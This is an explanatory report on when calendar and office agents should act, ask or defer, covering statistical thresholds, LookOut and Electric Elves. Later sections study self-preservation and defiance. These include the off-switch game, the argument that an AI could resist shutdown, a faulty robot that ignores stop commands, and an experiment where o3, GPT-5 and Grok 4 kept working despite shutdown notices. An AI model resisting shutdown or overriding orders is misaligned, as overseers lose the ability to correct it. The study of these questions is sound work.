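A single mistake raises the number of cases an agent needs to establish 95% accuracy from 59 to 93. CAP's 19 out of 20 has a lower bound of only 78%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that 9 approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the first estimate is much less precise. The lower bounds are 61% and 84%.

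The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If a user delays the same weekly meeting 59 times because of the same clashing class, the evidence is closer to one case than to 59. In *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026), a language model may answer without further reasoning only when a statistical test permits it. The paper counts all test decisions generated from one template as a single sample, so that near-duplicates do not inflate the guarantee.

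It also assumes that the user's habits are stable, which conflicts with the need for a long record. To collect 59 cases in a 15-week semester, an agent needs about four a week. For a weekly meeting, even a perfect record over the whole semester supports only 82%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that for some actions, the local record can never justify more autonomy, even if every outcome so far has been good.

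An agent could pool different kinds of decision to get more cases for measuring its accuracy, but this can hide a weakness in one kind. Suppose it is right about all 90 team meetings and 5 of 10 job interviews. Its overall record is 95 out of 100, even though it gets half the interviews wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends a separate record for each class of action.

### Picking the best of many rules

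When an agent chooses a rule for its record, that record tends to overstate the rule's accuracy. If 52 rules each have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tried on six cases, any one of them has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score. If the rules succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 92%. An agent that promotes the top-scoring rule will therefore very likely promote one that has a perfect score but is wrong 40% of the time.

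*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses versions of the two standard remedies to decide which machine-checked answers to accept. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 52 candidate rules, the lower bound on the success rate after 21 successes in 21 trials falls from 87% to 72%, and an agent needs 136 straight successes to establish a rate of at least 95%.

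The other remedy is to choose the rule on one set of cases and then test it on fresh ones. Only one rule is tested on the fresh cases, so 59 straight successes are again enough. This seems the better option for a calendar agent, which can pick a rule, keep asking the user for a while, and count only the answers that come after it picked the rule.

### What counts as a good confidence estimate now

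Machine-learning researchers study this problem as selective prediction, in which a model answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Recent work has changed what they require of a confidence estimate.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models with an ideal that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If a model is right about a share *a* of all cases, the ideal makes no errors up to a coverage of *a*. Beyond that, its accuracy at coverage *c* is *a*/*c*. CAP was right about roughly 52% of its long-run user's meetings, so with an ideal ordering it could have covered 32% of them without an error. Its actual accuracy at that coverage was 79%, 21 points below the ideal. No method could have closed all of that gap, because some of the user's choices were presumably unpredictable from what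 CAP recorded.

The order in which the estimate ranks the cases matters most here. If an agent changes its confidences from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, they may match its actual accuracy better, but the order is the same, so at any given coverage it keeps the same decisions and makes the same mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common way to rescale confidence, improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can change the order, reduced the gap the most. Calibration is still useful, since a user who sets a do-it threshold of 0.9 probably expects about 90% accuracy from decisions near it.

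A more practical test is whether the agent can meet a stated error limit. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set a limit, chose a confidence threshold to meet it on one set of questions, and measured the error rate on another. One of their confidence estimates was based on how much a language model's answers varied when it answered the same question several times. Some wrong answers hardly varied. With estimates based on variation, one model could not get its error rate on biomedical questions below 15% without abstaining on nearly every question.

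Results improved when Phillips and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. They used small models and short factual questions, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems. The underlying problem isn't limited to language models. A calendar agent's five closest cases can all agree but come from the user's previous job, so they may no longer apply.

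Several recent methods build the sample-size calculation into the choice of threshold. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted cases and the errors among them, then compute an upper bound on the error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this bound under the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for language models that grade other models' answers, and notes that an estimate that better separates right from wrong allows higher coverage at the same risk. (Conformal prediction is a related approach that produces a set of options likely to contain the right one.)

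Sometimes no threshold meets the requested error limit, and the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) then reports that the limit is unattainable. A calendar agent should be able to do the same. If a user asks for 99% accuracy on job interviews and the agent has seen only twelve, it should set the do-it threshold too high to ever reach.

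These guarantees can greatly reduce coverage, by an amount that varies by task. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) guaranteed over 80% agreement with human judgments while covering almost 80% of the test cases. Ding and colleagues set a stricter limit, at most 5% errors, on decisions that often took several steps of reasoning. Their most accurate model could answer 24.5% of 8,359 test decisions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%. One of the smaller models could answer none directly under this limit. The remaining decisions went to a slower mode of the same model, but the same trade-off between errors and coverage applies to an agent that hands decisions to its user.

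### How a rule should lose its autonomy

The guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which selects thresholds for image classifiers in this way, states that its bound covers an average error rate in one unchanged population, not individual images or arbitrary distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images shifted further from the training images, abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and the models became confidently wrong. An agent therefore can't rely on its own confidence to detect when a rule is out of date.

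The agent can instead track the rule's recent results. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network-repair agents with a "circuit breaker" for each category of incident. If failures within a time window exceed a limit, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category alone. The calendar agent could similarly go back from acting to suggesting.

With a limit of four errors in the last 20 decisions, a rule that is still 95% accurate would reach it by chance in 1.6% of 20-decision windows, while a rule whose accuracy has fallen to 70% would reach it in 89%. A limit on recent errors also reacts faster to a drop in accuracy than a lifetime record does.

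But the agent has to find out about its errors. If the user notices and reports only a third of them, a rule that is wrong 30% of the time appears to be wrong 10% of the time, and the chance of reaching the limit falls from 89% to 13%. Maes and Kozierok's log of automated actions helps only if the user reads it. It would be more reliable for the agent to ask the user about a random sample of the decisions it would normally make alone. If it asks about one in ten, it still makes 90% of these decisions alone and regularly gets answers that don't depend on the user spotting a mistake.

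An agent should lose autonomy more easily than it gains it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that a skill moves up a level only if the evidence supports it and a person authorizes the change, but moves down automatically when corrections become too frequent. To move up, a skill must have a correction rate (the share of its outputs that need correction) that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Read literally, the second condition would block a skill that had never needed a correction. Their small pilot measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule.

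The agent's autonomy should be reassessed after some changes, even if no errors have appeared. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a track record describes one combination of model, prompts and surrounding software, and changing any of these puts the record in doubt. A calendar agent's record is likewise in doubt when its user starts a new job. The agent can't always detect that change, so the user needs a simple way to return every rule to the suggestion stage.

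At that stage, a person still responds each time a rule is applied, but the responses aren't always reliable. Weber and Taneja warn that few corrections may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend periodic seeded checks of the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing approvals with later outcomes: if people approve more of an agent's actions unchanged but also have to reverse more of them, the agent should not get more autonomy. A calendar agent could count how many of the delays its user approved had to be undone before the meeting began.

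## Is high uncertainty by itself a good reason to hand over a decision?

Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do or how much trouble it would be to ask, and both matter to a handover. An agent that is 85% sure may have good reason to go ahead when it picks a meeting room, but not when it cancels a job interview. The expected-utility rule distinguishes these two cases, which a rule based only on uncertainty treats alike.

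### Four outcomes and a threshold

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out the comparison for software assistants. The agent considers an action A, and the user either has the goal G that A would serve or doesn't. That gives four outcomes, each with its own utility:

- *u*(A, G): the agent acts, and the user wanted it to.
- *u*(A, ¬G): the agent acts, and the user didn't want it to.
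- *u*(¬A, G): the agent does nothing, though the user wanted the action.
- *u*(¬A, ¬G): the agent does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the two expected utilities are

acting: *p* *u*(A, G) + (1 − *p*) *u*(A, ¬G)

not acting: *p* *u*(¬A, G) + (1 − *p*) *u*(¬A, ¬G)

Acting is better once *p* exceeds the value at which the two are equal, which Horvitz calls *p*\*. To find it, let *B* = *u*(A, G) − *u*(¬A, G) be the benefit of a wanted action, and *K* = *u*(¬A, ¬G) − *u*(A, ¬G) the harm of an unwanted one. Then

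*p*\* = *K* / (*B* + *K*)

In the earlier example, a wanted delay gained 10 points and an unwanted one lost 20, so the calendar agent should prefer delaying to doing nothing when it is more than 67% confident that the delay is wanted. For the job interview, where a correct cancellation gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 1,000, the threshold is 99%.

The threshold also changes with the circumstances, even if the agent's confidence stays the same. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers it, because a calendar window that opens needlessly covers less of the user's work. If the user is in a hurry, the threshold also falls, because a failure to act does more harm.

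### Asking as a third option

Asking has two utilities, one if the user has the goal and one if they don't. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, so asking is better than acting if the user doesn't have the goal. If they do, acting at once is better because the question only takes up time. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility will therefore do nothing when *p* is below one threshold, act when it is above a second, higher threshold, and ask when it is in between.

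In the delayed meeting example, suppose that asking the user a question subtracts *i* points and that the user answers promptly and correctly. Asking is then worth 10*p* − *i* points on average. Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above *i*/10, and acting without asking is better than asking if *p* is above 1 − *i*/20.

| Cost of a question | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | below 10% | 10% to 95% | above 95% |
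| 5 points | below 50% | 50% to 75% | above 75% |
| 7 points | below 67% | never | above 67% |

At 7 points, there is no longer a range of confidence in which the agent should ask, and only the original threshold remains. An agent that is 60% confident should leave the meeting alone, even though it is quite unsure what the user wants, because asking would be worth −1 and delaying the meeting −2.

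Horvitz points out that designers or users can also set the two thresholds directly, as users did with the tell-me and do-it thresholds, but that doing so implicitly assumes some set of utilities. In the delay example, a user who wants the agent to act only above 95% is behaving as if an unwanted delay were 20 times as bad as a question. A user who finds that ratio absurd would be better served by a different threshold.

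### LookOut

Horvitz used these thresholds in LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opens a message, LookOut goes through the following steps:

1. A text classifier estimates the probability that the user will want to look at the calendar or schedule something. Its initial training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.
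2. LookOut compares this probability with its two thresholds, and then waits, asks the user, or goes ahead.
3. If it goes ahead, it searches the message for a date and time, taking "tomorrow" to mean the day after the sender wrote it. It then opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment.
4. If it can't identify a particular time, it shows the most relevant day, week or month and leaves the rest to the user.

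The last step makes a mistake less harmful, because even after a wrong guess the user is looking at roughly the right part of the calendar and can correct the draft before saving it. This reduces *K* in the formula, so the agent can act at a lower confidence. A designer can therefore make an agent more autonomous without improving its predictions.

LookOut also adjusts when it offers help. Horvitz timed several people and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, before calling up the scheduling service. LookOut's wait before offering help follows the same pattern. If the user ignores a question from LookOut, the system withdraws it after a time that depends on how likely the user is to want the service.

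LookOut's classifier keeps learning from the user. If the user opens the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stores that message as a relevant example. Users can also replace the default utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz gives no figures on how often LookOut's choices matched what users wanted, so the system shows that the method is practical, but not how well it works.

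### When confidence is all the agent needs

A simpler case shows when uncertainty alone is enough. Suppose a right action is worth 1 and a wrong one −*L*. Asking is worth 1 − *c*, because the user supplies the right answer but the question costs *c*. With confidence *p*, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than 1 − *c* only if

*p* > 1 − *c* / (1 + *L*)

| Cost of asking (*c*) | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 19 |
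|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 97.5% |

The agent needs at least this much confidence to act without asking. At 95% confidence and *c* = 0.2, it should act if *L* is 0 or 1, and ask if *L* is 19.

If the agent uses a 90% threshold for every decision, it can lose much more by acting when it should ask than by asking when it should act. When it is 85% confident and *L* is 0, it asks, which is worth 0.80, although acting would be worth 0.85. When it is 95% confident and *L* is 19, it acts, which is worth 0 on average, although asking would be worth 0.80. The second error loses 16 times as much value as the first.

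The column for *L* = 0 contains a well-known result from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The system should reject the input if its most likely class has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With *c* = 0.2, this threshold is the 80% in the table.

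Chow's rule uses only uncertainty, and it is optimal if all mistakes are equally bad and all rejections are equally bad. Those assumptions may be roughly right for a machine that sorts letters by postcode, but they are clearly wrong for a calendar agent that both moves team lunches and cancels interviews. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which the loss depends on which mistake the system makes. The system should reject an input if the expected loss of its best answer is greater than the loss from rejecting. In the simple case above, a wrong action is worth 1 + *L* less than a right one, so the agent should ask if (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) is greater than *c*.

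### The case for a fixed threshold

The best argument for using uncertainty alone is still that users rarely know the other quantities they would need, such as the costs of different errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises the same objection to cost-sensitive methods in general.

A fixed threshold is also easy to inspect. If the calendar agent acts whenever its confidence is above 90%, its user can count the mistakes in the log and raise the threshold if there are too many. If the agent weighs utilities instead, the threshold may differ for every decision. A surprising action could come from a poor confidence estimate, a wrong figure for the harm, or a wrong guess about how busy the user was, and the user would have trouble finding out which.

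The confidence estimate also doesn't need to be as accurate when the threshold is fixed. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that if the threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the system answers either way. They used this to train classifiers that learn only which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold varies with the circumstances, the agent needs accurate confidence estimates over a much wider range.

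These are real advantages, but the first is weaker than it looks, because the user often only has to get the order of magnitude of *c* and *L* right. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the true *L* of a wrong action is 19, but the user guesses 9. The agent will act above 98% confidence instead of 99%. If it ignored the harm altogether, it would act above 80%.

A single threshold can be the wrong choice even when all mistakes are equally bad. Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class does better. If the calendar agent tends to be overconfident about cancellations but not about delays, it should have a higher threshold for cancellations for that reason alone.

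A fixed threshold for each kind of decision seems a sensible compromise. It reflects most of the differences in harm, and users can still understand it. But it can't adjust when the burden of asking changes from minute to minute.

Neither a fixed threshold nor the formulas above account for the value of an answer to later decisions. Suppose *c* is 0.2, *L* is 1, and the agent is 92% confident. Acting is worth 0.84 and asking 0.80, so the agent should act. But if the answer would also improve each of the next ten decisions of this kind by 0.01, asking is worth 0.90 and the agent should ask. An agent that has just begun to learn should therefore ask more often than it would under the formulas.

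### How much people mind being asked

People differ a great deal in how much they mind being interrupted. Schiaffino and Amandi surveyed 42 people who had used software agents. Ten percent didn't object to interruptions, 14% would not tolerate them at all, and the other 76% accepted them only if the matter was important and relevant to them. A single value of *c* would be wrong for many of these people.

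Asking users to supply the numbers in advance would only partly help. Sixty percent of the participants could name situations in which they would clearly prefer one kind of help to another. The rest could not, which Schiaffino and Amandi attribute mostly to inexperience with agents, since most of these participants probably did have preferences.

Their calendar agent learns these preferences by looking for patterns in its past interactions. For each one, it records the situation, whether it warned the user, made a suggestion or acted, whether it interrupted to do so, and how the user reacted. In one example, it had quietly notified a user about a clash between two events, one of them a meeting in the office, and the user had asked to be interrupted next time. This pattern made up 60% of the recorded interactions and nothing contradicted it, so the agent began to interrupt the user in such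 cases. In situations it has no information about, it uses its confidence in the solution instead.

In the comparison described earlier, this agent chose the right kind of help somewhat more often than one that used confidence alone. The test covered new events, overlapping events, events with too little travel time between them, and business events on holidays. When a problem was rare and the user wanted only a warning, the two agents did about equally well, presumably because the confidence-based agent had too few cases to reach high confidence in a solution.

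The improvement is modest. The test also somewhat favored the learning agent, because Schiaffino and Amandi scored both agents against the same stated preferences they had used to generate the interactions. People who react inconsistently would be harder to learn from.

### Why an unsure agent has reason to defer

In the calculations above, uncertainty is one number among several. It has a more special role when the agent is unsure what the user wants and the user knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze this case with a simple model. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

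- carry out the plan at once, which is worth *U*;
- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot gives +10 a probability of 60%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot instead leaves its off switch alone and defers to a person who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is therefore worth 4 points more than acting at once.

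The same reasoning applies to any distribution. If the person allows the plan, it must be good, and if the person stops it, it must be bad, so a robot that wants what is best for the person loses nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option as

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0) }

E is the expected value and Pr is the probability. The first term is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the second is what it gains over acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the plan could be either good or bad.

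This depends on the person's answer carrying information about *U*. If the person answers by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 point and going ahead is worth 2, so the robot should go ahead. If the person sometimes errs, and gains and losses are of equal size, the robot should defer only to someone who is more likely to be right than it is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

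Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns what an imperfectly rational person values from a set of that person's choices.

### How learning wears that reason away

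The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points and deferring is worth 9.5. If an interruption subtracts 1 point, deferring is worth only 8.5 and the robot should act alone. At 60% confidence, the robot should still defer, because deferring is worth 5 points even after the interruption and acting is worth only 2.

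A robot can become more certain without changing its best guess. Suppose its estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. Deferring is then worth about 3.1 points more than acting. If further evidence reduces the standard deviation to 2 but leaves the mean the same, the advantage falls to about 0.2 points, which even a small penalty for interrupting someone would cancel.

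A calendar agent is supposed to ask less as it learns more, and its user wants it to. If the user can still undo a delay or cut off the agent's access, the agent's willingness to defer matters little. Asking less is more worrying in an agent that could also prevent people from stopping it, because it would use the same calculation to decide whether to let them.

An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by keeping the agent unsure forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more uncertain than their evidence warranted. These robots deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

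Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a limitation that later became the main objection. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may have reason to disable its off switch, find out what the person wants in some other way, and then decide. In the 60% example, a robot that could learn *U* for certain by itself would also earn 6 points on average, without asking anyone.

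Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it. The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defends it in the exchange. It is aimed at the research program of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. In the newsletter's deliberately silly example, an AI system has learned that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its makers want to shut it down, and they argue that it is still unsure which color they like. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. The system was unsure about the color but not about the goal, so it had no reason to defer once it knew the color.

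Russell replied that such a system would have to start by giving zero probability to everything people actually want, which a competent designer would avoid. A system with a broad range of initial beliefs would stay somewhat unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. If its estimate of people's wishes ended up off by 0.1%, people would probably still be far better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring before it is certain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. Because it can foresee that point, it also has a reason to resist being shut down before then. He doubts that any learning rule anyone can write today would bring a system close enough to human values for this to be safe.

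The newsletter concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a system could form a wrong model of people's wishes that nobody can correct. If that can't happen, it does little harm for the system to defer less over time, because it stops asking only once it knows what people want.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further doubts about the argument for deferring. The argument assumes that the agent values learning, and some agents might not. An agent that does value learning may still not be certain that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

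### When a robot should disobey

An agent may also have good reason to defer less as it learns what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. People make mistakes, so some orders don't serve their own preferences. A robot that infers these preferences from all the orders it has received can sometimes recognize such an order. Suppose a user has asked for a fifteen-minute delay 30 times and now types "150". An agent that simply obeys will set a delay of two and a half hours, when the user probably meant to type "15".

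Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and strictly better unless the person never errs. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the person made more errors, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to do so. Unlike their robot, a calendar agent can check an order with the person, and asking "Did you mean 15 minutes?" is probably a better response to a strange order than obeying or overriding it.

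The result changes if the robot's model lacks something the person cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that follows every order. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it should but still does better than one that follows every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. But when an agent learns rules from a few dozen cases, irrelevant features also produce more rules that fit those cases by accident.

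They also propose a check. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and works out whether it would have obeyed based on that estimate. It should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, no preferences it can represent explain these orders, so it is probably missing a feature and continues to obey. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Their overall advice is that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

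### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly this can go with a small programming error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in half the cases and −50 in the other half. The person knows which case it is. There is a 10% chance that the robot's formula contains a sign error and gives +54 instead of −50.

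The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. It interprets the person's orders correctly, but the error makes it treat the warning as a recommendation. The bad case comes up 5% of the time with a faulty robot, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. All the other cases together can raise the average by at most 1.45 points, so on average the person loses points by using the robot.

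A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it, because it calculates that carrying on is worth 54 points and stopping is worth none. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which is worth 0.9 points on average.

Carey also finds a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the calendar agent stores both "delay" and "cancel" as "change the meeting", and always cancels when it carries out a change. During the trial period, it observes the user delaying meetings and correctly predicts "change" every time. It passes the check, then cancels meetings the user would have delayed. The check misses the error because the agent scores its predictions using the same faulty categories.

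### Does a request to stop change the agent's mind?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less pessimistic. He objects that arguments that an advanced AI system would resist a shutdown, even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, tend to leave out the shutdown request. An urgent request from people to stop is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and the agent should update its beliefs before it decides.

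A person's objection can be enough reason to stop a plan that an agent is almost sure about, if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose an agent is 99.5% sure that its plan is worth +10 and gives a 0.5% chance to a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value is about 5, so the agent would go ahead. If a person who judges such plans correctly 90% of the time then objects, the probability of disaster rises to about 4.3% and the expected value falls to about −34. The agent should now stop, even though the person's 90% reliability is well below the agent's initial 99.5% confidence. An objection matters less when the possible gain and loss are equal. If an agent is 95% sure that a plan is worth +10 rather than −10, the same person's objection lowers the expected value from 9 to about 3.6, so the agent still goes ahead.

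So an agent that already takes a rare disaster seriously has a strong reason to listen to objections, even when it is nearly certain. But if it gives the disaster a probability of zero, no objection will change its mind. Carey's faulty robot draws the wrong conclusion even from a clear objection. Thorstad accepts that a sufficiently confused or indifferent agent would ignore people. He argues that anyone who expects this has to state and defend that assumption, and that it doesn't follow from the fact that agents will sometimes misjudge what people want.

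Thorstad discusses an experiment that provides some evidence about real systems, though it doesn't test this reasoning directly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the share fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's share fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models responded to explicit instructions, but the experiment reveals little about how they would weigh an objection against their own confidence.

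Formal guarantees of compliance depend on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of the kind Carey criticizes will comply with shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent has all of the person's observations. The latter often fails in practice, because people often stop a machine when they have noticed something it hasn't detected.

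Carey proposes making the stop command independent of the agent's beliefs. A small, separate module would watch for the command and override everything else, and it should be simple enough for its designers to verify. A calendar agent, for example, could have a button that cuts off its access to the calendar no matter how confident the agent is. The agent could still use expected utility to decide when to ask. The module works only if the agent has no incentive to get around it. In one of Carey's games, a trivial reward for avoiding the button was enough to make the faulty robot avoid it.

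## What happened when office agents learned when to ask?

The agents of the Electric Elves had to decide when to ask a person, and they learned how to do so from their own users. CAP never faced that decision, because a person accepted or overwrote every suggestion it made. The Electric Elves ran in 2000 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, in the offices of the researchers who had built them.

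### The Friday agents

Each user had a personal agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday read its user's calendar and estimated the user's location from workstation activity. Some users also carried a Palm VII handheld computer, which could be connected to a GPS receiver. Friday could contact its user through a workstation dialogue box, the Palm, or a mobile phone.

Scerri and colleagues list four decisions that Friday could make itself or hand over:

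- whether the user would attend a meeting on time;
- whether the user was willing to take on an open role, such as giving a research talk;
- whether to close the auction for such a role and assign it to someone;
- whether to order lunch for the user, and what to order.

In the auctions, each Friday bid for its user by stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. Decisions about meetings were the most frequent and the hardest. If Friday concluded that its user would be late, it could delay or cancel the meeting. It then informed the other attendees' Fridays, which informed their users, so one agent's mistake affected everyone invited.

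According to USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the project and was interested in using such agents to track individual soldiers and sailors in maneuvers involving thousands of troops.

### One tree for the choice, another for the permission

The researchers modeled the learning on CAP, which they considered successful. Friday used C4.5 to grow two decision trees from its user's answers. The first predicted what the user would want done, for example a five-minute delay. The second predicted whether the user would want Friday to do this without asking. If the second tree predicted yes, Friday carried out the first tree's choice. Otherwise it handed the decision to the user.

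*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the dialogue box that both trees learned from. The box appeared when Friday detected a problem, such as a user who was about to be late. It explained the problem, listed the possible responses, and included a check-box for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. The user's choice of response became a training example for the first tree, and the check-box supplied one for the second.

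The first tree used eleven attributes and the second used twelve. The attributes included the user's seniority, office location and current location, the meeting's time and place, and the number of attendees. Friday's predicted response was also an attribute, presumably the extra one in the second tree. Including it would have let a user allow Friday to make short delays by itself but require it to ask before cancelling anything.

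The second tree predicted the user's permission rather than measuring how sure the first tree was, unlike the confidence thresholds Maes and Kozierok used to decide on a handover. That permission could reflect the user's trust in the agent, the harm a mistake would do, and how much the user minded being asked. Users didn't have to put numbers on any of these. But a user who ticked the box was answering about "situations like this", and the tree determined which situations counted as alike.

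### What the first tests showed

The first live test lasted two weeks and used the real meeting schedules of five people, with two Palms and one GPS receiver among them. Friday relearned continuously and applied its new rules to the next decision. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues give results for two of the more experienced users:

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions recorded | 20 | 10 |
| Errors in predicting the user's choice | None after the first 10 meetings | Continued |
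| Autonomy the user allowed | Full | None |

They suggest that User 2 was hard to predict because the user tended to respond differently each time. The user delayed one meeting by five minutes, cancelled another, and reported attending or not attending others. With ten decisions and four kinds of response, there were on average two or three examples of each.

The two users' reactions seem sensible, but the test is weak evidence of how well the agents had learned. User 1's agent was right about ten times in a row, which shows with 95% confidence only that its accuracy was at least about 74%. Even that figure is generous, because the count starts just after the agent's last error. User 2's record ends after ten decisions. User 1's agent had only just stopped making mistakes by that point, so with ten more meetings User 2's agent might have done about as well. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues also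 don't compare the agents with a simple alternative, such as always predicting the user's most common choice, as Mitchell and colleagues did for CAP.

The results also provide almost no information about the second tree. User 1 allowed full autonomy and User 2 allowed none, so the tree could have predicted each user's permission perfectly without using any attributes.

Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, tested more directly how well agents learned permissions, using 58 meetings from users' scheduling programs. They split the meetings at random five times, each time using 36 for training and the other 22 for testing. Accuracy rose with the number of training examples, usually up to 91% (20 of the 22 test meetings). Training on more than 36 examples did not improve it further.

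Scerri and colleagues later called the initial tests promising, but the 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often users wanted Friday to ask. If they wanted it to ask about 85% of meetings, an agent that always asked would score 85%. A needless question also lowers the score as much as an action the user would not have allowed.

The tree still made some errors. Tambe and colleagues found that users' answers sometimes appeared inconsistent for moderately important meetings. The users may have been inconsistent, or the attributes may have left out something that mattered to them. Either way, the tree had trouble with the meetings where it was most needed, since a designer could probably write rules in advance for trivial meetings and crucial ones.

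### Around the clock

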